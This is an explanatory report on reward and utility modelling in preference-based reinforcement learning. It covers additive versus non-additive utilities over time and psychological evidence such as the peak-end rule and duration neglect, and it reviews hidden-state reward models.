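# Non-linear utility functions in deep preference-based reinforcement learning, and what they assume about how people compare trajectories

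## What is a utility function here, and where can it be non-linear?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, from people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives the agent a number after each action, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. People struggle to express good performance as a formula over a robot's sensor readings, but they can watch two short recordings and pick the better one. Preference-based methods collect such choices, use them to fit a function that scores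 behaviour, and train the agent on the scores.

The utility function scores each stretch of behaviour with one number, and a higher number means that a person is more likely to prefer it. Because behaviour unfolds over time, any utility function assumes something about how good and bad moments combine into an overall judgement, usually that they add up. Researchers have proposed alternatives, often called "non-linear", but they use that word for at least three different things.

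### From a choice between clips to a trained agent

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent takes an action and the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, and a segment, or clip, is an unbroken part of a trajectory.

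The preference-based version of this setting replaces the reward function with a judge who compares two segments, A and B. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) notes that a single number per trajectory can represent the judge's preferences as long as every pair of trajectories is comparable. The survey uses "utility" rather than "reward" because the judge's real criterion may not take the form of a reward. The fitted function only has to lead to the same best policy as that criterion.

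People are not perfectly consistent, so the method also needs a preference model, a formula that turns two utilities into a probability of choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp U(A) / [exp U(A) + exp U(B)] = 1 / (1 + exp(U(B) − U(A)))

The probability of preferring one trajectory to another depends only on the difference between their utilities. Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to predict who wins.

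Christiano and colleagues combined this formula with a neural network. The network, written r, takes what the agent observes at one moment and the action it takes, and outputs a number, the step reward. The utility of a clip is the plain sum of its step rewards, also called its partial return:

U(A) = r(o₁, a₁) + r(o₂, a₂) + … + r(oₖ, aₖ)

Fitting the network means choosing parameters that make the observed choices probable. This is done by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum, over all comparisons, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. A choice given probability 0.73 adds 0.31 to the loss, while one given 0.05 adds 3.0, so confident mistakes increase the loss much more. If the judge calls the clips equally good, the label counts half for each. If the judge cannot compare them, the pair is left out of the data.

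The judge never says which moment decided their choice, a difficulty Wirth and colleagues call the temporal credit assignment problem. Because the step rewards are summed, the loss pushes all of them up equally in the chosen clip and down equally in the rejected one. The network has to learn which steps matter from many comparisons. Observations that repeatedly appear in chosen clips end up with high scores, and the effects of incidental ones average out.

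The whole algorithm runs as three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximise the sum of predicted step rewards.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. It favours pairs on which several separately fitted networks disagree.
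3. Supervised learning refits the networks to all the comparisons collected so far.

The loop keeps the judge's labels up to date with the agent's current behavior. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys.

The model assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so no predicted probability falls below 5%, however far apart the utilities are. The level of the step rewards is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every step reward raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount and leaves the predicted choice unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalize the rewards to an average of zero before training the policy on them.

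With 700 human labels per task, the method trained agents that nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 labels each. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Comparing clips also worked much better than comparing single frames. A comparison of longer clips was more informative than a comparison of shorter ones, although it was less informative per frame. These results give a practical reason to ask people about clips, but the model then needs a rule for combining the moments within each clip.

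Summing step rewards is still the norm. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes most methods as closely following the 2017 framework, adding only ways to save labels or improve policy learning. *SP3O* (2026) likewise says most existing work assumes that a person judges a segment by the undiscounted sum of its rewards. *PrefO2O* (2026), a method for transferring preferences to new tasks, uses the same summed step rewards, Bradley-Terry model and cross-entropy loss.

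### What the surveys mean by "non-linear"

Surveys present the 2017 method as a leading example of a non-linear utility, which is confusing because its utility is a sum. Wirth and colleagues classify utility functions as linear or non-linear by how they depend on features, the measurements that describe a behaviour. A linear utility multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. A neural network can combine its inputs in almost any way, so they class it as non-linear. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2022) does the same, and in the same passage describes the utility of a segment as "sum-decomposable", meaning that it is a sum of one term per step.

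Neither survey is wrong, because linearity here describes how utility depends on features, not how it accumulates over time. A utility is additive over time if it is an equally weighted sum of step rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action. Swapping one moment of a clip for another changes an additive utility by the same amount, whatever the other moments are and wherever in the clip the swap takes place. If the size of the change depends on either, the utility is non-additive.

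The surveys do draw this second distinction, but under other names. Wirth and colleagues separate "reward-based" utilities, which score each state and action, from "return-based" ones, which score a trajectory as a whole. They also note that a utility built from step-by-step scores has to be linear across the steps, so any non-linearity has to be in how each step's features are scored. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) discusses linear and neural reward functions separately from methods that drop the Markov assumption, which is that reward depends only on the current state and action.

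Keeping the two questions apart gives four combinations, and all four exist.

The classic utility function is **linear in the features and additive over time**. For example, a walking robot might get one point per unit of forward speed and lose a tenth of a point per unit of energy at every step, with the total as its utility. This form is easy to fit because the difference between two clips' utilities is the weights times the difference between their summed features. But if the judge prefers a moderate speed to a slow or a fast one, no weight on speed can represent that preference. The designer has to foresee the problem and add another feature, such as speed squared.

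The 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues is **non-linear in the features and additive over time**. The network can learn on its own that moderate speed is best. It cannot represent the same speed as fine in one clip and bad in another because of an earlier event, unless the current observation still carries a trace of that event. In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues loosened this limit a little by giving the network the last four observations instead of one, but they still summed its outputs over time. They also mention a recurrent network, which carries a memory forward, as an option for environments that the agent sees only in part.

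**Linear in the features, non-additive over time.** Here the features describe the clip as a whole. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) taught a two-armed robot how to move groceries across a checkout counter. Users either clicked on a better trajectory in a ranked list or pushed the arm to a better position by hand. The utility was a weighted sum of features. Part of it added up over the points of the path, but other features were the smallest distance between the object and nearby surfaces in each third of the movement, the object's largest tilt, and a frequency analysis that distinguished a smooth lift from a bobbing one. None of these is a sum over moments. For example, a 30-degree tilt raises the maximum in an otherwise steady movement, but not in one where a mug has already tilted by 40 degrees. Dividing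 the movement into thirds also lets the utility depend on timing, which can matter because the robot may need more care near the end, when it sets the object down.

In a subtler case described in the 2017 survey, Akrour and colleagues sorted states into clusters and used the share of a trajectory's states in each cluster as a feature. Wirth and colleagues point out that these shares depend on the trajectory's length, so they do not reduce to features of single states. One visit to a good cluster counts for a tenth of a ten-step trajectory but a twentieth of a twenty-step one. If all the clips have the same length, however, each share is a count divided by a constant, and the utility is additive. Whether a model is non-additive can therefore depend on the clips as well as the formula. The theoretical paper *Dueling RL* (2021) assumes a score that is linear in an arbitrary numerical description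 of the whole trajectory, and treats summing over steps as a special case.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) also starts with features of the whole trajectory, such as average speed and minimum distance to the closest car in driving. It models utility as a function of these features using a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that narrows as data come in. The resulting utility is non-linear in the features and non-additive over time, but the paper chose a non-linear function to reduce the number of features needed, not for any reason to do with time. In its mini-golf task, a robot arm hits a ball towards one of eight targets, and users differ in which targets they like. A linear utility would need many features, such as the distance to every target, while a non-linear one needs only the speed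 and angle of the shot. With a Gaussian process, the number of features has to stay small to keep the computation manageable.

A deep network that processes a whole clip before scoring it also belongs to this last group. The most direct way to build one is to use a network with a memory of earlier events.

### A worked example, and curved functions of the total

"Non-linear" can also mean that a utility adds up the step rewards and then applies a curve, such as a square root, to the total. By the swap test this is not additive, because a step worth one point raises the square root from 0 to 1 if the rest of the clip is worth nothing, but only from 3 to 3.16 if the rest is worth nine. Yet the utility depends only on the size of the total, not on order, history or any special moment.

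As an example, clips A and B each have three steps. Clip A's steps score 2, 2 and 2, which is a steady, decent performance. Clip B's steps score 0, 0 and 5, so nothing much happens until something very good does at the end. In the table, we apply four rules to these scores and put the results into the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Utility | Clip A | Clip B | Probability that the judge picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
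| Sum of step scores | 6 | 5 | 0.73 |
| Average of the peak and the end | 2 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Square root of the total | 2.45 | 2.24 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the square roots | 4.24 | 2.24 | 0.88 |

The second rule is a simple version of the peak-end rule, the finding that people's memory of an episode tracks its most intense moment and its ending more than its total. It reverses the predicted preference from clip A to clip B. It is also sensitive to order. If the good moment in clip B comes first, so that the scores run 5, 0, 0, the sum is still 5, but B's utility under this rule drops from 5 to 2.5, which raises the probability of A from 0.05 to 0.38.

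If a real judge picks clip B, the loss is 0.05 under the peak-end model and 1.31 under the additive model. Fitting the additive model would then raise its scores for B's moments and lower its scores for A's, even though the original scores were right under the peak-end model. A wrong assumption about how moments combine can therefore distort the scores for individual moments.

The square root of the total keeps A ahead but weakens the prediction. Any increasing function of the total keeps A ahead, because the clip with the higher total still has the higher utility. A judge who never made errors would therefore give the same answers under the sum and under its square root. If the judge does make errors, the square root changes only how often each clip is chosen, and a single pair is not enough to detect this. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a common extension of Bradley-Terry that multiplies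 the utilities by a coefficient for the judge's precision. A coefficient of about 4.7 brings the square-root prediction for A and B back to 0.73. But for totals of 106 and 105, the sum still predicts 0.73, while the square root with the same coefficient predicts 0.56, because one extra point matters less when there are already a hundred.

The last row of the table shows why it matters where the square root is applied. Taking the square root of each step score and then adding gives an ordinary additive utility with different step rewards, which a neural network could learn with the 2017 method unchanged. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which infers a person's attitude to risk from their behaviour, makes the same distinction between a utility applied to each stage's reward and one applied to the entire return.

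Applying a curve to the total matters most when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one policy always earns a total of 4, and another earns 0 or 10 with equal chance. The gamble has the higher expected total, 5 against 4, but the lower expected square root, 1.58 (half of √10) against 2. Economists call ranking the policies by expected square root risk-averse. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) associates a straight line with indifference to risk, a curve that flattens out with buying insurance, and a curve that steepens with buying lottery tickets. The curve has to be applied to each outcome before averaging. Taking the square root of the average instead would rank the gamble higher again, at 2.24 against 2. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023), which compares 17 ways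 of stating an agent's goal, treats the two orders as different formalisms.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that no step reward can replace the curve for any of the standard risk-averse utilities: exponential, quadratic and isoelastic (a family that includes the square root). As the arithmetic above illustrates, the value of the next point depends on how many points the agent has already collected, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot account for that number.

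Preference learning research has paid little attention to this subject, partly because judges rarely see the risk in an action. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, observe that standard queries often show deterministic trajectories, while a real robot's action can have many possible outcomes. They put cumulative prospect theory, a model in which losses count more than gains and rare events get too much weight, inside the Bradley-Terry formula, and tested it on a simulated robot that moves among pedestrians. When the simulated users were sensitive to risk, the learner that modeled this sensitivity chose clearly better actions by those users' standards than one that assumed plain expected utility. When the users were not, the simpler learner did better because the other's extra parameters were a hindrance. All the users were programs,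 so the experiment shows that a mismatch between model and judge leads to worse choices, but not which model fits people.

A person comparing two finished clips faces no gamble, so applying an increasing non-linear function to each clip's total reward never changes which clip scores higher. Non-linearity in the features has been routine since neural networks became the standard way to score clips. Order, history and the weight of particular moments can reverse a choice between two clips, so the rest of this report focuses mainly on non-additivity over time.

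## What does adding up rewards assume about the judge, and do people judge that way?

The additive model treats the judge as someone who scores each moment of a clip on its own and then adds up the scores without error. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, describe the assumption in almost those terms. Nobody thinks that labellers do this arithmetic in their heads. For the model to hold, their choices only have to come out, allowing for some noise, as if they did. That still amounts to five assumptions about them:

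1. Moments are independent. A good or bad moment changes the verdict by the same amount, whatever else happens in the clip.
2. Moments count equally. The worst moment and the last one get no extra weight beyond their own scores.
3. Order is irrelevant. Two clips made of the same moments in a different order are equally good.
4. Length counts in proportion. Twice as much of the same behaviour is twice as good, or twice as bad.
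5. Nothing outside the clip matters, including what led up to it and what would have come next.

An extreme moment can decide a comparison even when every step has equal weight. If a robot falls over, the network can score the fall at −8 and ordinary steps close to zero. The sum and a rule based on the worst moment give different results when the robot falls again. A second fall worth −7 takes the total from −8 to −15, but the worst moment is still −8, so a judge who goes by the worst moment would rate one fall and two falls about the same.

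An additive utility can also depend on order indirectly. A video of a robot arm stacking blocks shows the same positions as the video played backwards, so a network given only positions must assign both the same total. A network that is also given velocities can distinguish stacking from unstacking at every moment, and can assign one a higher total.

The assumption about length makes no difference when both clips are equally long, as they are in the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues. It does matter when the agent trains, because the agent maximises the sum over whole episodes, which can be much longer than the clips the judge saw.

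### Why designers kept the sum

Bewley and Lecue show that if the judge's verdict on a trajectory is the sum of its step rewards, the agent's goal has the same structure as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so any existing algorithm can train on the fitted reward unmodified.

The sum also deals with the temporal credit assignment problem by spreading each label over every step of the two trajectories. Bewley and Lecue's algorithm does this explicitly. It divides the possible states and actions into regions and gives each region one step reward. To set these rewards, it first uses the comparisons to estimate an overall score for every trajectory, then credits each step with an equal share of its trajectory's score. A region's reward is the average share of the steps that fell inside it.

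Suppose one 200-step trajectory scores +10 and spends 150 steps in a region, while another scores −10 and spends 50 steps there. Dividing each score equally among its 200 steps gives +0.05 and −0.05 per step, so the region's average reward is (150 × 0.05 − 50 × 0.05) / 200, or 0.025. Bewley and Lecue regard equal shares as the weakest assumption available when nobody knows which steps produced the score.

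They do not think that people judge this way. They attribute the sum's appeal to "simplicity and mathematical convenience" and warn that it may badly misdescribe human judgement. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) make a similar objection in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. A person watches a clip from start to finish, so an early event can change how they see a later one, and human memory is too limited to weigh every moment equally.

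### Peaks, endings and length

Psychologists have studied how people combine moments into an overall judgement, mostly by asking them to look back on pain or discomfort. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most of the students found less painful but still unpleasant. The experimenters varied the order of the trials and the hand used.

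The students then chose which trial to repeat. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, so a student who added up the discomfort would never choose it, but 22 of the 32 students did. Their choices depended on how the long trial ended. For 21 students, discomfort fell by at least two points on a 15-point meter during the ending, and 17 of them chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no improvement and split almost evenly. The meter might have drawn attention to particular moments, so the researchers repeated the experiment without it, and 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

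The peak-end rule accounts for both groups. For most students, the worst moments of the two trials were about equally bad, but the long trial had a better ending. For those who felt no improvement, the worst moments and the endings were about the same in both trials.

Kahneman and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Varey and Kahneman in which people judged somebody else's discomfort from a list of ratings, supposedly made every five minutes. The average of the highest and the last rating explained 94% of the variation in these judgements, and adding duration explained only 3% more. People judged the sequence 2-5-8 to be much worse than 2-5-8-4, although the second adds five minutes of discomfort to the first. The plain average is also lower for the longer sequence, but only slightly, at 4.75 compared with 5 for the shorter one. The average of peak and end drops from 8 to 6, which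 fits the large difference in judgements better.

People can prefer the longer episode without ignoring its length. Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, imagine someone who adds up all the discomfort and then adds the final change. For this person, an episode with discomfort ratings of 2-5-8 scores 15 + 3 = 18, and one with ratings of 2-5-8-4 scores 19 − 4 = 15. The longer episode is rated less bad even though every minute is included in the total. Choices like those in the cold-water study therefore show only that people do not judge by the plain sum.

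Hospital studies tested the role of length more directly. In 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman published recordings of pain from 154 patients during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 during lithotripsy, which uses shock waves to break up stones. The colonoscopies took between 4 and 67 minutes, but Ariely and Loewenstein report that duration had no significant correlation with the patients' later ratings of total pain.

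*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a follow-up randomised trial of 682 patients. For half, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, so that the procedure ended more mildly. These patients rated the pain of the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the other group, and later rated the total discomfort at 4.4, compared with 4.9.

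The procedures took about 27 minutes in one group and 28 in the other, so the trial is weak evidence about the effect of length. It is better evidence that patients don't weigh every minute equally. Average pain over the whole procedure was 3.5 in the group with the milder ending and 3.7 in the other. If patients had weighed every minute equally, the groups' remembered discomfort should have differed by roughly 0.2 points, but it differed by 0.5. This comparison is rough because patients rated pain and remembered discomfort on different scales.

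The same trial also contains better news for the additive model. Across all the patients, these features of the recorded pain correlated with remembered discomfort as follows:

| Feature | Correlation with remembered discomfort |
|---|---|
| Average pain | 0.56 |
| Peak pain | 0.44 |
| Pain in the middle three minutes | 0.40 |
| Pain in the final three minutes | 0.33 |
| Pain in the first three minutes | 0.32 |
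| Duration | 0.10 |

The average was the best single predictor, and the ending predicted no better than the beginning. The average includes the peak and the ending, so these correlations don't show how much weight each moment gets. But when clips are equally long, each clip's sum is its average multiplied by the same constant. A model that sums rewards over such clips would therefore have captured much of what these patients remembered, though it would have missed the extra influence of the ending. Duration neglect, the most striking departure from the sum in these studies, cannot affect a comparison between equally long clips.

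The wider literature supports the peak-end rule. In a meta-analysis, *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found a large peak-end effect that held across all the conditions they examined. It was stronger than the effects of an experience’s duration, beginning, least intense moment and overall trend.

Kahneman and colleagues thought there would be exceptions, with length mattering when an episode was much longer or shorter than expected, and first moments sometimes dominating memory. A peak can also lose its influence, as when a hopeful episode ends in disappointment. Other researchers dispute that endings get extra weight simply because they come last, and attribute the apparent effect to other processes.

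The evidence for duration neglect is more mixed. Ariely and Loewenstein describe experiments by Schreiber and Kahneman in which people did judge longer unpleasant sounds to be worse, but the effect of extra time did not depend on how unpleasant the sound was. If people were adding up the unpleasantness of each moment, an extra second of a loud noise would worsen their judgment more than an extra second of a quiet one. In Ariely's *Combining Experiences Over Time*, volunteers received painful heat or pressure, and duration affected their ratings only when the intensity changed along the way.

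Ariely and Loewenstein argue that the weight people give to how long an experience lasts depends on what they are asked. A colleague who asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was probably wants to know whether it is worth visiting, so a sensible answer leaves out how many days you stayed. But someone choosing between two dental procedures has good reason to care how long each takes.

To test this, Ariely and Loewenstein played people 27 annoying sounds lasting 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds. One group rated each sound by itself, a second named the payment they would want for hearing it again, a third rated it against a standard sound, and a fourth chose between it and the standard. Duration mattered more to people making decisions or comparisons, and the gap was largest between those who rated each sound by itself and those who chose between two. A labeller who picks one of two clips is doing much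 the same task as the people who chose, so studies that use single ratings may exaggerate how far labellers would ignore differences in clip length.

### Order and the company a moment keeps

Research on how people like to arrange events provides evidence against the assumptions of order and independence. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 95 Harvard students about dinners at a fancy French restaurant and a local Greek one. Of the 82 who preferred French food, only 20% chose to have the French dinner in two months rather than in one month when it was the only dinner on offer. When they had to schedule both dinners, one for each date, 57% put the French dinner second. Many people apparently want a good thing soon when they consider it alone, but want a series to improve over time.

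Another experiment comes close to the swap test for additivity. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 51 museum visitors to plan five Saturday nights. When they would eat at home on the other four nights, 88% preferred a French dinner on the third Saturday to one on the first. The researchers then added a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday to both plans. If people judged a plan by adding up the value of each evening, even with less weight on later ones, this would not change which plan they preferred, because the addition is the same for both. But the share who preferred the French dinner on the third Saturday fell to 49%. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people like to spread good things out, so a treat at the end makes an early one more attractive.

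They turned the two motives into a formula:

value = Σ uₜ + β Σ dₜ + σ Σ |dₜ|

Here uₜ is the utility of period t. The gap dₜ is what the person would have received by period t if the total had been spread evenly, minus what they have actually received. A positive gap means that better things are still to come. A positive β means the person prefers improvement, and a negative σ means they prefer even spreading. If both are zero, only the sum of the utilities remains.

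Under this formula, clip A from the earlier example, with scores of 2, 2 and 2, has no gaps, so its value is 6. Clip B, with scores of 0, 0 and 5, has gaps of 1.67, 3.33 and 0, so its value is 5 + 5β + 5σ. The judge prefers B if β + σ is greater than 0.2. If the good moment in B comes first instead, the first two gaps become −3.33 and −1.67, and the value is 5 − 5β + 5σ. Moving that moment changes the value by 10β, although the sum of the scores is still 5.

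Order also affects how people judge pain they have already felt. Ariely compared three sequences of pain whose levels each added up to 20. People rated pain that rose through levels 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 as worse than pain that stayed at 4, and rated the steady pain as worse than pain that fell through the same levels from 6 to 2.

The preference for improvement depends on people seeing the events as one series. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors to schedule a weekend with an irritating aunt and a weekend with friends. When the two weekends were consecutive, 90% chose to see the aunt first. When one visit was the coming weekend and the other was six months away, only 52% did. The moments of a clip follow each other without a break, so this evidence suggests that people will be more inclined to judge the clip as a whole than to score each moment separately.

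### From felt pain to watched clips

In most of these experiments, people judged experiences they had been through themselves or expected to go through, whereas a labeller only watches an agent for a few seconds. How far the findings apply to labellers depends partly on what causes the effects.

Some of the causes that Loewenstein and Prelec propose for the preference for improvement have no obvious equivalent when a labeller compares a robot's trajectories. People save a good dinner for last because they enjoy looking forward to it, and make an unpleasant visit first to end the dread. They also get used to what they have, so a decline feels like a loss. These effects come from living through a sequence or imagining doing so, and a labeller does not have to live through what the robot does. Two other causes could also apply to an observer. The last thing a person sees tends to be the most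 prominent in memory, and people may perceive any series as rises and falls and give the falls more weight.

There is some evidence that observers follow the peak-end rule. The people in Varey and Kahneman's experiment judged a stranger's discomfort from numbers alone. In the early colonoscopy research, the attending doctors and nurses estimated each patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's ratings. According to Kahneman and colleagues, these estimates too depended mainly on the worst and final moments, and not on duration. But these observers were judging how somebody felt, while a labeller usually judges how well an agent has done a task, which for many tasks depends on the result.

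Another difference is that a labeller can often watch a trajectory again. In their human experiments, Bewley and Lecue placed the two videos side by side, because showing one after the other might let the first set the standard for the second. They looped the videos for as long as the person liked, hoping that seeing every part many times would reduce the peak-end effect, though they expected this to help only partly. They did not compare looped videos with videos that played once, so it is unclear how much the looping helped.

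In the cold-water study, most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this knowledge had little to do with their choice. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that duration neglect is a matter of attention, since people had the information and did not use it. If the same is true of the moments in a clip, replaying the clip will remind labellers of what they have forgotten but won't make them weigh every moment equally. Directing their attention may work better. Ariely and Loewenstein cite an experiment by Rinot and Zakay in which people who had to judge the duration of each annoying sound, as well as its annoyance, gave duration more weight in their overall evaluations.

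The peak-end rule seems more likely to matter for long clips or whole episodes, such as the 200-step trajectories in several of Bewley and Lecue's tasks, than for short clips. The experiments on felt discomfort used episodes that lasted from several seconds to over an hour. In a clip of one or two seconds, as in the 2017 method, the peak and the ending are only moments apart, and the labeller may take in the whole clip as a single event.

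There is little direct evidence about how people judge agents. Bewley and Lecue collected choices from about 60 people, but they fitted only additive utilities to those choices, so the results cannot show whether another rule would have predicted them better. Early and colleagues used programs to generate all their labels.

*PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of video game play but does not test how people compare them. In the study, 25 people watched recordings of their own play and marked how their feelings had changed. They gave ratings only around predicted turning points, and the software filled in the rest, which reduced the workload without lowering the quality of the ratings. The study started from the peak-end rule and did not test it. Participants rated their own feelings and did not have to decide which of two players or agents had done better.

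The assumption that nothing outside the clip matters raises a different problem, which Bewley and Lecue consider more fundamental. People think about what could have happened and what may happen next. A labeller might mark down a robot that nearly dropped a mug, or prefer a car about to reach its destination, even if the recorded steps look equally good. Replaying the clip doesn't prevent this, and may give the labeller more time to think about it.

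### Bias or good reason

Labellers who care about order are not necessarily making a mistake. Early and colleagues point out that such a dependence on order can come from cognitive biases, but also from sensible preferences about things the agent's state leaves out.

One of their simulated tasks is a clear case of the second kind. An agent moves around a square and earns reward in a treasure zone, but only if it has already collected a key from another zone. A judge who prefers key-then-treasure to treasure-then-key has therefore understood the task correctly. But the recorded state contains only the agent's position, so being in the treasure zone is worth one point per step in some trajectories and nothing in others, which no sum of scores for separate positions can represent.

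In this case, the designer could keep the additive model by adding a variable to the state that records whether the agent has the key. That is harder when nobody can define the variable exactly. Early and colleagues give the example of a gymnastics routine made up of several manoeuvres. The judges can see when one ends and the next begins, but they would struggle to define that transition in terms of joint angles. The judges' attention to order is part of their expertise, and the state description is at fault.

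As an example of bias, Early and colleagues imagine a program that plans holidays and learns from customers' star ratings. The customers may give most weight to the best day and the last one, even if they enjoyed each day independently of the others. The choices in the cold-water study are another example. Kahneman and colleagues call them a mistake, partly because none of the students mentioned an advantage of the long trial that would make the extra pain worthwhile. The researchers also believed that the same students, if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds, would have taken it rather than keep their hand in the slowly warming water.

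Preference labels don't record why a judge preferred one clip to another. Early and colleagues note that the mathematics is the same whether the missing information is in the judge's mind or in the environment, where only the judge can see it. Suppose a model learns from people's choices that the end of a clip counts for more than the beginning. The labellers may have forgotten how the clip began, or they may know that a mug has to be upright when the robot lets go of it. The model fits both cases equally well, so it remains unclear whether the agent should learn to please both kinds of labeller.

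## How can a utility take account of what happened earlier?

To handle cases like the key and the treasure, Early and colleagues add a hidden state, which is a few numbers that summarise the trajectory so far. Their utility is still a sum of step rewards, but each step reward depends on the hidden state as well as on the current state and action. The reward is therefore non-Markovian, and the utility is non-additive.

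### A sum with a memory

Two equations define the model:

hₜ = δ(hₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ)

U = r(s₁, a₁, h₁) + r(s₂, a₂, h₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T, h_T)

Every trajectory lasts T steps and starts from the same hidden state, h₀. At each step t, the function δ combines the previous hidden state with the current state sₜ and action aₜ to produce the new hidden state hₜ. The function r then scores the step. If r does not depend on the hidden state, the model is the additive one.

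In the key-and-treasure task, the recorded state is only the agent's position. The hidden state is a single number that starts at 0, switches to 1 when the agent enters the key zone, and stays at 1 after that. The step reward equals the hidden state while the agent is in the treasure zone, and is 0 everywhere else. Suppose that in one clip the agent visits the key zone and then spends three steps in the treasure zone, and in another it visits the same places in reverse order. The table leaves out the walk between the zones, which gives no reward in either clip.

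| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key first: position | key | treasure | treasure | treasure | |
| Hidden state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Step reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Treasure first: position | treasure | treasure | treasure | key | |
| Hidden state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Step reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the true utilities are 3 for the key-first clip and 0 for the other, a Bradley-Terry judge picks the key-first clip 95% of the time. But any additive utility over positions gives both clips the same total, the score of the key zone plus three times the score of the treasure zone, so it predicts 50%. Training on this pair cannot improve the prediction, because changing either zone's score changes both totals equally.

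If the additive model were also given the agent's actions, it would distinguish these two clips, but for the wrong reason. The treasure is above the key, so the agent walks up in one clip and down in the other, and the model could learn to reward upward moves. An agent that walked up past the key without collecting it would then score just as well.

The two equations can also represent rules that don't look like sums, if the hidden state holds the judge's verdict so far and each step's reward is the change in that verdict. For example, a judge might rate the earlier clip, with scores of 5, 0 and 0, by the average of its peak and its end. The verdict is then 5 after the first step and 2.5 after the second and third. The changes are 5, −2.5 and 0, which add up to the correct utility of 2.5. The second step gets a penalty, although nothing bad happened in it, because it gave the clip a worse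 ending.

The hidden state is a fact about the world in the key task, and something in the judge's mind in the peak-end example. Early and colleagues find the psychological reading more interesting. They describe three classes of use:

- **Stages that are hard to define.** In the gymnastics routine, the hidden state would keep track of which manoeuvre the gymnast is performing.
- **Moods.** A personal assistant robot might learn from its owner's occasional satisfaction ratings. The owner's mood affects which driving style or evening meal they want, and depends on what has happened to them before.
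- **Biases.** For the holiday planner, the hidden state would capture the biases in the customers' ratings.

The model assumes that the hidden state does not affect what happens next in the environment. If the key also opened a door on the way to the treasure, the model would not apply. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study this harder case, in which hidden facts affect the environment and the learner receives only noisy observations. A reward model without memory can fail here too, because two histories may end in the same observation but imply different expected rewards. Their learner uses the history to estimate how likely each hidden situation is, which requires a model of how the environment works. They prove an upper bound on the error in the learned reward. More comparisons reduce the part of the bound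 due to having few labels, but not the part due to errors in the environment model.

### Memories designed in advance

Several researchers had already given the judge a memory, but they chose its form in advance. In the simplest form, the memory fades. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of tests for preference-based methods, includes a "myopic" scripted teacher that gives a weight of 1 to the last step of a clip, 0.9 to the one before, 0.81 to the one before that, and so on. A step ten steps before the last counts about a third as much as the last one.

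This teacher is a special case of the hidden-state model, in which the running total shrinks by a tenth at every step before the new score is added. It rates the earlier clip A, with scores of 2, 2 and 2, at 5.42, and clip B, with scores of 0, 0 and 5, at 5. If the 5 came first, B would be rated 4.05. But every score shrinks at the same rate regardless of what happens at other steps, so no such rule can make the treasure worthless without the key. Lee and colleagues used the teacher to test how well existing methods handled it, but those methods still fitted plain sums.

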